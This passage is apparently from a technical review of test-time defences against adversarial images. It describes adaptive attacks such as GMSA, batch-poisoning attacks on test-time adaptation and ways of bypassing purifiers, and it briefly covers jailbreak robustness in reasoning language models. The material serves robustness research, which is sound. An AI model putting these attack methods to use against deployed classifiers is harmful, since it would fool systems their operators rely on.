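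In the basic version, dent, the 128 images in a batch share one scale and shift, and the defence takes 30 steps. Dent+ gives each image its own scale and shift and takes six steps. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One adversarially trained network scored 59.5% without the defence, 74.7% with dent and 82.3% with dent+, not far below its clean accuracy of 89.6%.

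Lower entropy does not by itself make a prediction more accurate. If the defence could change the class scores directly, a small step to reduce entropy would change the score of class k in proportion to p_k(log p_k + H), where p_k is the probability of class k and H is the entropy. This quantity is largest for the class that already has the highest probability, so small steps would never change the predicted class. Dent instead adjusts parameters inside the network, which can change the predicted class as a side effect. But the objective still favours the current prediction, as in the anti-adversary defence.

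Wang and colleagues argued that dent does not obfuscate gradients, because its updates are deterministic and numerically stable, and even one step helps. They also tried two adaptive attacks. The first put one attacked image in a batch with 15 clean ones, and dent still improved on the adversarially trained network within ten steps. The second computed AutoAttack perturbations with the adaptation switched off. For an ordinary network at the small budget of 1.5/255, these perturbations left dent with 82.5% accuracy, compared with 21.2% when AutoAttack ran on dent itself. The second attack was probably a weak test, because AutoAttack's images tend to transfer poorly.

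Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, also crafted attacks with the adaptation switched off, but used PGD with losses designed to produce confident errors. They tested dent+ with seven robust networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With one of these networks, accuracy was 80.1% when AutoAttack ran on dent+ directly, 61.7% under transferred AutoAttack and 58.4% under transferred PGD. The network alone scored 57.3%. Attacks that ignored the defence therefore lowered accuracy far more than the one aimed at it, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients.

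For each of the seven networks, the lowest accuracy with dent+ was between 0.6 points lower and 2.4 points higher than without it. Even these small gains are uncertain, because the networks alone were tested against AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, while dent+ was tested against each attack separately.

### Fine-tuning on training images

Yan and Ng (2021), in *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, change the whole network for each image. Their method, which they call post-training, tries to reduce the problem to a choice between two classes:

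1. Record the class that the classifier predicts for the received image.
2. Attack the received image with 20 steps of PGD and record the new prediction as the "neighbour" class.
3. Draw equal numbers of training images from the two classes.
4. Fine-tune the network on them with adversarial training, then classify the received image.

If an attack has just pushed an image across a decision boundary, a second attack may push it back, in which case the neighbouring class is the correct one. On CIFAR-10, one of the two classes was correct about 87% of the time. In the faster version of step 4, the defence adds the perturbation found by the second attack to every training image.

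This version raised the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 46.8% to 64.5% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. On a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, the best version raised accuracy by about seven points to 54.9%. But Yan and Ng computed the perturbations on the original network and tested the fine-tuned one on the same images, so this was a transfer attack that did not take the defence into account.

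In one of their control experiments, they fine-tuned on random images from the full training set, without using the received image, and accuracy still rose to 57.9%. Extra training may have improved the network a little, but an 11-point gain is more easily explained by the attack having been computed for different weights.

Yan and Ng also argued that random fine-tuning makes the gradient unpredictable. They compared the gradient for the same image after two separate runs and found that its sign differed for 8.7% of the pixel values. Because the sign agreed for the other 91%, an attacker who simulated the fine-tuning once would get a usable direction for PGD, and averaging over several runs would improve it. Yan and Ng did not report such an attack, and they considered direct tests with query-based attacks too slow.

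*Adversarial Robustness via Runtime Masking and Cleansing* (Wu, Yuan and Wu, 2020) introduces RMC, a defence that fine-tunes the network for each query and carries the updated weights over to the next. RMC first builds a store of clean training images and adversarial versions of them, all correctly labelled. For each query, it finds the 1,024 stored images whose features in a deep layer are closest to the query's. It fine-tunes the network on these images until the loss on a held-out part stops falling, then classifies the query with the new weights. Before the next query, it trains briefly on random clean images to limit the side effects of learning from such an unusual sample.

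This design depends on the adversarial images. In one example, an attacked picture of a car had features like those of trucks, so its nearest clean neighbours were mostly trucks, and training on them would have strengthened the mistake. The nearest images in the full store had many different labels. Wu and colleagues expect this variety to make the network unlearn the fragile patterns that the attack exploits. The "cleansing" in the name refers to this unlearning, and the "masking" refers to deliberately hiding the gradient.

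RMC raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 6.7% to 87.5%. The attack used the network's weights from the end of training, and the store contained examples made with the same attack. When Wu and colleagues left examples made with the attacker's method out of the store, accuracy under PGD hardly changed, but accuracy under FGSM fell from 85.3% to 63.1%.

Wu and colleagues then tried a stronger attack, PGD-Skip, in which the attacker knows every earlier query and attacks the network after it has adapted to all of them. Accuracy fell to 14.9%, although the attack still did not account for the fine-tuning that its own image would cause. They considered PGD-Skip impractical because an attacker would have to see all the traffic and prevent other queries from arriving in between.

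In response, they extended the defence so that it also keeps updating the stored adversarial images. In one setting, accuracy was 19.3% when the attacker's knowledge was current and 63.7% when it was 100 queries out of date. In another, the same delay lowered accuracy from 39.5% to 30.6%, so old information can still be useful to an attacker.

Wu and colleagues also measured the effect of cleansing without masking by omitting the fine-tuning for the current image. Accuracy after 5,000 earlier queries was 26.2%, so the network had become somewhat more robust, but most of the 87.5% accuracy depended on the attacker not knowing the current weights.

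### Corrections inside the network

Two of the defences that Croce and colleagues studied change a network's activations but not its weights. One treats classification as a control problem. It relies on the assumption that the activations of clean images lie close to a simple, low-dimensional surface in each layer, and that those of an attacked image drift further from these surfaces as the image passes through the network. The defence finds the surfaces in advance, using a method such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. For each query, it adds a correction to every layer's output and adjusts the corrections by gradient descent to move the activations back towards the surfaces.

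This method, called closed-loop control, can fail in the same way as purification, because the nearest point on the surface may belong to the wrong class. The designers reported only 11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so Croce and colleagues examined the stronger claim of 50% at 2/255. No trained model was available and some settings were undocumented, so they trained their own version, which scored 34.5% under the designers' type of attack. PGD and APGD, using the approximate gradient described earlier with the corrections held fixed, reduced this to 9.5% and 5.6% respectively, compared with 0% for the network alone.

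The other defence uses a neural ordinary differential equation (ODE). A conventional network extracts features z from the image, and the equation

dz/dt = h(z)

moves them for a fixed time before the last layers classify the result. The designers train h so that it has stable equilibrium points. If features start near one of these points, the equation carries them towards it, which should cancel a small perturbation. But stability does not guarantee the right class. If the attack moves the features far enough for the equation to carry them towards another equilibrium, the same dynamics increase the error.

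The designers reported 57.76% at 8/255 with a robust network as the feature extractor. As mentioned earlier, the AutoAttack transfer test for this defence mostly used clean images. Under transferred APGD, the defence scored 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the network alone. The ℓ2 results were similar, at 58.2% with the equation and 59.1% without it. These differences are too small on 1,000 images to prove that the defence does harm, but they give no sign of a benefit.

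### Moving after the attacker

Wang and colleagues say that dent has a "last move advantage" because it adapts after the attacker has chosen a perturbation. They call the attacker's gradients stale because each attack step uses a gradient computed for the previous version of the model. Yan and Ng similarly argue that a fixed model gives the attacker full information about the defender, whereas a model that adapts can use information about the attack.

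A last move is worth much less if the attacker knows the rule that determines it. Against a defence that adapts to a single image, the attacker solves

maximise L(f(x + δ; θ(x + δ)), y) over all permitted δ.

This objective already includes the defender's response, and the attacker can simulate that response before submitting anything if it is deterministic. The gradient is out of date only if the attacker doesn't repeat the adaptation on the current image. The defender also has to respond without knowing the correct class, so it relies on a substitute such as entropy or the labels of similar images.

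Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, made an early case for models that keep changing after deployment, but to counter a different attack. The attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image repeatedly. With an error rate of 2%, finding such an image takes 50 attempts on average, so the classifier would be wrong on more than 99% of 10,000 queries. Keeping that figure to 5% would require an error rate on ordinary images of about 0.01%, which Goodfellow thought unattainable on many tasks. Adversarial training does not help against this attack and may raise the error rate on clean images.

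To avoid repeating a mistake, a defence has to retain information from earlier inputs. dent resets its parameters after each batch, so an attacker who resubmits the same batch gets the same predictions. RMC retains information between queries, but it may still repeat a mistake because it never receives the true label of a query.

Sometimes the attacker cannot simulate the defence's response, for example because the defender draws random numbers after receiving the images or keeps weights that depend on queries the attacker has not seen. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that an evaluation should state whether the attacker knows the defence's current state and can choose the order in which images arrive. An attacker who controls the order can collect many images and group them into the most damaging batches. Chen and colleagues report that they could break dent completely this way, although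 their main tests kept the natural order.

### The Greedy Model Space Attack

Suppose a defence Γ receives a set of attacked images U′ and learns a new model Γ(U′) from it. The attacker then has to solve

maximise the loss of Γ(U′) on U′, where Γ(U′) minimises the defender's own objective on U′.

This is a nested, or bilevel, problem. Each time the attacker changes U′, the model changes too, and the new model may classify the new images correctly. When the adaptation is a long training run, differentiating through it is much less practical than unrolling a few dozen purification steps.

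A simple way to attack these defences is to create images that fool the current model, let the defence adapt to them, attack the adapted model, and repeat. Chen and colleagues call this the Fixed Point Attack. It can fail to converge, because images that fool one model may not fool the model the defence produces by adapting to them.

Their Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) looks for images that fool many possible versions of the model:

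1. Start with the model as it was before any adaptation, and use PGD to find perturbations that fool it.
2. Run the defence on the attacked images and save the model it produces.
3. Use PGD again, this time to raise the loss on all the saved models at once. One version of the attack maximises the average loss, and another maximises the lowest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
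5. Choose the set of images that caused the highest loss on the model adapted to that same set.

The attack relies on the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer between models. It never differentiates through the adaptation, and can use a different random seed from the defender's. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The AutoAttack and PGD perturbations were transferred from a static model, and the last column gives accuracy under whichever version of GMSA lowered it more.

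| Defence | Static model, AutoAttack | AutoAttack | PGD | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dent+, robust network | 57.3% | 61.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| RMC, ordinary network | 0.0% | 94.2% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, robust network | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining | 45.3% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

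Transferred PGD removed nearly all of dent+'s apparent gain, so GMSA was not needed against it. Against RMC, most of the drop came from running the defence and attacking the result, which the Fixed Point Attack also does. With a robust network, RMC was worse than no defence.

RMC was more accurate under PGD (97.6%) than on clean images (93.1%), so the transferred perturbations helped the classifier. This is probably because the stored adversarial images have similar perturbations and are correctly labelled, which makes the perturbation a clue to the right class.

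The attacker in these tests did not know RMC's current weights, and this favoured the defender. However, every query came from the attacker, so the tests don't show what would happen if many queries from other users arrived between the attacker's.

Domain-adversarial training shows why it matters to test a defence with the full attack. Chen and colleagues took this method for adapting to new kinds of data and tried it as a defence. It trains a new network on the labelled training images and the unlabelled attacked ones, so that the features of the two sets become hard to tell apart. It kept 54.0% accuracy under the Fixed Point Attack but almost none under GMSA.

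Chen and colleagues were surprised that adversarial retraining still had a lead of almost nine points. Here the defender trains a new robust network from scratch, with fresh randomness, after the attacker has committed to the images. The attacker had trained ten networks in the same way and used GMSA to attack them, but the resulting perturbations did not transfer fully to the defender's new network.

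Among these tests, this is the best result for a defender who moves last, but it seems to come from keeping the weights secret rather than from learning about the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network was also more accurate when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy. An attacker with more than ten networks might reduce this advantage, and one who could query the new network before the defender replaced it might remove it. The defender also has to complete an adversarial training run for every batch.

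### Theoretical guarantees from seeing the test inputs

Transductive learning uses the test inputs as well as the training data, and it can have provable benefits. In 2020, Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser studied a setting with no perturbation budget, where the attacker may replace the test inputs with anything. Their learner receives labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs, and uses both to decide which test inputs to classify and which to decline.

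According to Chen and colleagues, a successful learner makes few errors on the attacked inputs it accepts and rejects few clean inputs. The guarantee applies to families of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way.

The defences above do not satisfy these conditions. dent, RMC and post-training must answer every query, so they cannot set aside an input that looks unlike the training data. They also use large neural networks, whose VC dimension is usually far too high for such a guarantee to be informative given the available data. Minimising entropy and fine-tuning on neighbours also differ from the procedure in the proof.

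Chen and colleagues tested URejectron, one of the algorithms from this work, with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs. It worked as intended against transferred PGD. But perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack passed its filter and caused many errors. It also rejected harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness. The theory rules out both kinds of failure when its assumptions hold.

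### Attacks on other images in the batch

A defence that learns from a shared batch also lets one user's images affect another user's results. Researchers have studied this mainly in test-time adaptation, which updates a model on unlabelled test images to cope with natural changes such as noise or bad weather. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked five such methods, including TENT, the entropy-minimising method on which dent is based.

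Their attacker changes some images in a batch to make the model misclassify the unchanged ones. The attacker does not know any true labels, so the attack targets the features in the network's last hidden layer. At each step, the attacker simulates the adaptation and adjusts the perturbations so that the features of the unchanged images move away from the centre of their predicted class, towards the average of the whole batch, and away from their values before the update. The perturbations can affect the unchanged images only through the updated model, so the attacker has to compute gradients through the update.

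On CIFAR10-C, an artificially corrupted version of CIFAR-10, TENT's error rate on unchanged images was 19.7% without an attack. The table shows the error rate when the attacker could alter part of a batch of 200 images by up to 8/255.

| Images altered | Error on the unchanged images |
|---|---|
| None | 19.7% |
| 10 | 24.8% |
| 20 | 30.0% |
| 40 | 38.0% |
| 80 | 48.2% |

The smallest attack used ten images, or 5% of the batch, so these tests do not show how much harm a single image could do. A simpler method that only re-estimates the normalisation statistics, without taking gradient steps on the model's parameters, was also vulnerable. Its error rose from 20.0% to 38.9% when the attacker altered 40 images. An attacker who knew TENT's original weights but not its latest ones still raised TENT's error to 36.0%.

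Rifat and colleagues also tested several countermeasures. Filtering out images with uncertain predictions did little, because most of the altered images had low entropy. Replacing the mean in the normalisation layers with the median was largely ineffective, because an attacker could compute the perturbations with ordinary normalisation and transfer them. Mixing in the statistics from training helped somewhat, lowering TENT's error from 38.0% to 33.6% at the strongest setting, but it also limits how much the model can adapt to the new data.

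They did not test dent. If dent+ keeps the training statistics, it should be less exposed, because each image then has its own scale and shift. However, its objective also includes a term that may link the images in a batch. Resetting after each batch would confine any damage to that batch. RMC does not reset, and Wu and colleagues left open whether an attacker could exploit this with a sequence of altered queries.

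*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) considers an attacker who wants particular images misclassified rather than lower accuracy overall. An operator could find this harder to notice, since the true labels are not available during deployment.

Recent papers differ in how far they test defences against attackers who know about the adaptation. *ATAC* (2025), a correction method for CLIP, includes two attacks designed with full knowledge of its components. One deliberately triggers the correction while raising the loss over the whole pipeline, using EOT to handle the random image changes. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) computes its attacks on a surrogate model and leaves attacks through the adaptation itself to a separate study. Its results are therefore evidence about transferred perturbations, which dent and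 RMC also appeared to resist at first.

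## What optimising for every query costs

A static classifier answers each query with one forward pass through its network. A per-input defence does far more work. If it takes K gradient steps from each of R starting points or random draws, one answer costs roughly

R · K · (F + B) + C,

where F and B are the costs of a forward and a backward pass through the network it optimises, and C is the cost of the final classification. A backward pass usually takes one to two times as long as a forward pass. The Hedge Defense takes 20 steps from one starting point, so it needs 20 passes of each kind before it classifies. SOAP takes five steps for each of eleven budgets and processes two copies of the image at every step, which makes 110 of each. Defense-GAN's main settings, with 200 steps from ten starting points, require 2,000 of each through its generator.

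### Measured running times

Croce and colleagues timed nine defences against the same classifiers without them. The table adds LINAC, using its designers' estimate.

| Defence | Main work per query | Running time compared with the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | Solving one equation | 2× |
| LINAC | 320 fitting steps on a small network | about 2× |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 gradient step | 4× |
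| Anti-adversary | 2 gradient steps | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | 10 gradient steps through a detector | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | 21 forward and 20 backward passes | 46× |
| Closed-loop control | 5 forward and 4 backward passes | 59× |
| Yoon and colleagues | 200 passes through a score network | 176× |
| Mao and colleagues | 40 gradient steps on several altered copies | 407× |
| SOAP | 111 forward and 110 backward passes | 518× |

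The number of passes predicts running time well for the Hedge Defense but badly for closed-loop control, where nine passes took 59 times as long as one. Closed-loop control also projects the activations of every layer, and its classifier was so small that these projections probably took most of the time.

How much a defence multiplies the running time also depends on the speed of the classifier. Rusu and colleagues found that fitting LINAC's small network takes about as long as one prediction by its classifier, a very large WideResNet-70-16, so the defence roughly doubles the running time. With a classifier ten times faster, the same fit would multiply the running time by about eleven. Fitting also roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Rusu and colleagues altered the training images at random before encoding them, which made it hard to compute the encodings in advance. The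 computation needed for fitting grows with the number of pixels, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

Times in seconds are easier to interpret, but they depend on the hardware. RIDE took 140 seconds per ImageNet image on a Titan X, an old graphics card. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) timed diffusion purifiers on an H100, a much faster card. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image with 100 denoising steps. A purifier by Lee and Kim took 15.88 seconds with 200 steps, and 46.98 seconds with 620 steps spread over eight rounds of adding and removing noise.

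Other papers give quite different figures for the same two defences. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that Lee and Kim's purifier takes just over an hour for 100 images on an RTX 3090, or about 36 seconds each. The RTX 3090 is the slower card, so the settings must have differed. *DRIFT* (2025) lists DiffPure at 5.52, 11.06 and 17.07 seconds per image for three noise levels, because more noise takes more steps to remove. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that running time depends largely on image resolution. Comparisons between papers are therefore reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

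Even the lower figures would require many GPUs for a busy service. At 4.13 seconds per image, a million queries a day would keep 48 H100s fully occupied. RIDE would need about 1,600 Titan X cards for the same number of queries.

### The attacker's bill

An attacker who includes the defence in the attack has to rerun the defence at every step. Against RIDE, ten steps take about 23 minutes per image. An attack with 100 steps and 20 random samples per step needs 2,000 runs and takes about 3.2 days. The table shows the same calculation for the diffusion purifiers, using the H100 times. NADD is the faster purifier that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

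| Purifier | One run | 10 steps | 100 steps, 20 samples | The same for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 140 s | 23 minutes | 3.2 days | 8.9 years |
| Lee and Kim, eight rounds | 46.98 s | 8 minutes | 26 hours | 3 years |
| DiffPure | 4.13 s | 41 seconds | 2.3 hours | 96 days |
| NADD | 1.08 s | 11 seconds | 36 minutes | 25 days |

These times are for a single card and count only forward runs of the defence, which is roughly what BPDA requires. Computing exact gradients with checkpointing takes several times longer. More cards shorten the wait but do not reduce the total computation.

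Researchers who test their own defences also need this extra computation, and many reduce it by running a weaker attack. RIDE's white-box test stopped after ten iterations. Blau and colleagues attacked only the classifier underneath their defence, because they considered a direct attack computationally impossible. *Keep It Real* took its main accuracy figures for diffusion purifiers from an earlier paper, which used PGD with ten iterations. Its own attack, run on only a small number of images, used twice the perturbation budget and left Lee and Kim's purifier with about 20% accuracy, compared with 42.15% in the earlier figures.

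Other researchers keep the attack strong and test it on fewer images. Wesego and Rooshenas call TARO's extra computation moderate in ordinary use but acknowledge that it matters more under strong adaptive attacks, which they ran on 128 or 64 images. Using fewer images makes the result less certain, but weakening the attack would make the defence look more robust than it is. If researchers attack every defence for the same amount of computing time, the slowest one faces the fewest attack steps and can appear the most robust even if it has just as many adversarial examples as the others.

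A defence that takes hundreds of times as long as an ordinary prediction can still be practical to test properly. The attack that broke SOAP ran the defence once in each of 1,000 iterations, and each run takes as long as 518 ordinary predictions. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, measured 0.28 milliseconds per prediction for a network of similar size. At that speed, all 1,000 runs of the defence take just over two minutes, about as long as a single run of RIDE.

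### Whether the cost deters attackers

The running time of these defences could become a strength, as Croce and colleagues hope, if it slowed the attacker down more than the defender. Making the defence slower does not achieve this by itself. If one run takes time D and an attack needs N runs, the attack takes N · D. If the defence becomes ten times slower, both the answer and the attack take ten times as long, and the attack still takes as long as N answers.

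The defender gains only if the design also increases N or makes each gradient take disproportionately more computation. Randomness can do this by forcing the attacker to average over many draws, but the gain is limited because many attacks succeed with one draw per step. Encryption has a much better ratio of attacker's work to defender's work, because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost nothing to the work of someone who has it. No per-input defence discussed here has been shown to have a similar property.

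The defender also has to run the optimisation for every query, while an attacker can prepare an adversarial image once and submit it many times. With N = 2,000, preparing one adversarial image takes as much compute as answering 2,000 queries. The defender therefore uses more compute than the attackers unless they prepare at least one new image for every 2,000 queries the service receives.

In a decision-based attack on a deployed service, the defender does most of the computation, because it has to run the optimisation for each of the attacker's queries. Answering 10,000 queries with DiffPure would occupy an H100 for more than eleven hours. Slow answers hold the attacker back, but so would a limit on queries per user, which requires almost no computation.

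Attackers can often avoid running the full defence. Perturbations computed on the classifier alone removed nearly all of dent+'s apparent gain. Against the Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues used 250 attack steps, each with four random runs of a shortened version of the defence. Each run took 11 passes instead of the full defence's 41, so the attack needed about a quarter of the computation.

Rusu and colleagues estimate that attacking LINAC from many source models takes about 100 times as much computation as a standard evaluation. Their bypass attack took less computation and reduced accuracy slightly further. It doesn't run LINAC's optimisation. Instead, it trains one small layer, which needs only 100 passes through the training set and then works for every image. Training ten surrogates with guessed keys took ten times the computation of training one and reduced accuracy only modestly.

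The argument that slow defences deter attackers is strongest for diffusion purifiers, because attacks using full gradients worked much better against them than BPDA did. An attacker therefore has to run the slow purifier many times, which might put off a casual attacker. Someone with a strong reason to fool the classifier could still rent a graphics card for a few hours or days.

That barrier also falls as purifiers become more efficient. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) reduced the time for ten sampling steps on a CIFAR-10 image from 64 seconds to 7, and memory use from 27.4 GB to 3.4 GB. An ordinary consumer graphics card can now compute gradients through the defence, which its designers wanted for their own adaptive tests but which also helps attackers.

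### Spending the computation on a larger static model

A defender with spare computing power could instead run a larger adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues tested the neural ODE defence, which doubles the running time, on two adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smaller network, a WideResNet-34-10, had 53.9% robust accuracy without the defence and 52.2% with it. The larger, a WideResNet-70-16, had 66.56% without the defence. The defence's designers claimed 71.28% with it, but Croce and colleagues measured 64.20%.

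The numbers in these names give the network's depth and its width relative to a standard design. The computation a convolutional network needs grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width, so the larger network needs about five times as much per image. Its robust accuracy was almost 13 points higher, partly because it was also trained with additional real images. The Hedge Defense multiplies the running time by 46, which is enough computation to run the larger network about seven times, but it did not improve a WideResNet-28-10 that had 59.2% robust accuracy without it.

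LINAC allows an even more direct comparison because its classifier is itself a WideResNet-70-16. Rusu and colleagues chose LINAC's settings to match the 93% clean accuracy of the best adversarially trained networks of the time. LINAC takes about twice as long per image as the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, but its robust accuracy was at most 35.32%, even though the attacker did not have the key.

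A static model does take a lot of computation to train. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and the best models also learn from huge numbers of synthetic images. Someone who has only a few images to classify, or who cannot retrain the model, may still prefer to spend the computation on each query. CLIP is a natural candidate, because adversarial training weakens its broad ability. But optimising for each query is an advantage only if the defence holds up under direct attack.

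Language models raise the same question about cost, but a reasoning model spends the extra compute generating a longer chain of intermediate text before it answers, rather than fitting anything to its input. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that longer reasoning made many attacks less successful, with some important exceptions. A later reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), found that this benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden, and that longer reasoning can make a model less robust when attackers can see that reasoning. These results concern instructions in text and are not evidence about image purifiers.

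### Cheaper defences

The most direct way to speed up these defences is to take fewer steps. Rusu and colleagues suggest that LINAC could stop fitting each image once the loss is low enough, though they did not test this. NADD uses a type of diffusion model that needs fewer steps, and cleans an ImageNet picture in 29 steps. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as 47 times faster than the previous best method, but their own timings show it is about 43 times faster. It is only about four times faster than DiffPure.

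NADD also adds more noise than earlier purifiers, and corrects the result to keep it within a ring around the received image, because a result too far away may lose the picture's content and one too close may still be adversarial. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best purifier. They say the method does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they also suspect that the extra noise helps by deceiving white-box attacks. If so, a better attack might remove some of the measured robustness. The shorter process should make this easier to check, because it allows backpropagation through every step.

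Distillation goes further by training a new network to do in very few steps what a diffusion model does in many. *DBLP* (2025) reports that such a purifier takes 0.2 seconds per image. *Keep It Real* examines a purifier that compresses and reconstructs each image. This purifier takes 1.5 seconds to process 100 images and the classifier takes 0.5 seconds, so using both takes four times as long as classifying alone. Under ten iterations of PGD at 4/255, accuracy with this purifier was 35.88%, about six points lower than with Lee and Kim's.

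A purifier that applies the same short calculation to every image takes little compute to run or attack, so its designers have little reason to rely on a weak test.

Singh and colleagues removed the extra cost completely. Their method, robust feature inference, first appeared under the title *Fast Adaptive Test-Time Defense with Robust Features*. It changes only the last layer of a trained classifier, which multiplies a list of features by a set of weights β_c for each class c. The defender finds the main directions uᵢ in which the features of the training images vary, and the amount of variation λᵢ along each. Each direction then gets a score for each class:

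sᵢ = λᵢ (β_c · uᵢ)².

A high score means the direction varies a lot and matters to the class. The defender keeps the K directions with the highest scores for each class and removes the part of the weights that depends on the other directions. The defender does this once, before any query arrives, and the number of weights stays the same. With a WideResNet-28-10, prediction took 0.378 milliseconds before the change and 0.376 after. The neural ODE defence took 0.734 milliseconds and the anti-adversary defence took 2.97.

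The gains are small. Under PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.2 points for four adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. Singh and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.53% to 60.72% on a stronger network. However, the same table gives 60.21% under the FAB attack alone, and an image that FAB can attack successfully is not robust, so the true gain is at most 0.7 points. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* also avoids retraining, by identifying the neurons that matter most to each class. It reports average gains of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet, with little extra computation.

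Singh and colleagues also tried a version that adapts at test time by calculating the directions from the test images. They tested it with perturbations computed on the original classifier, which tends to make adaptive defences look better than they are. The fixed version was still more accurate for three of the four adversarially trained networks, and less than a percentage point behind for the other. They concluded that whether a defence needs to adapt to individual inputs at all is an open question.
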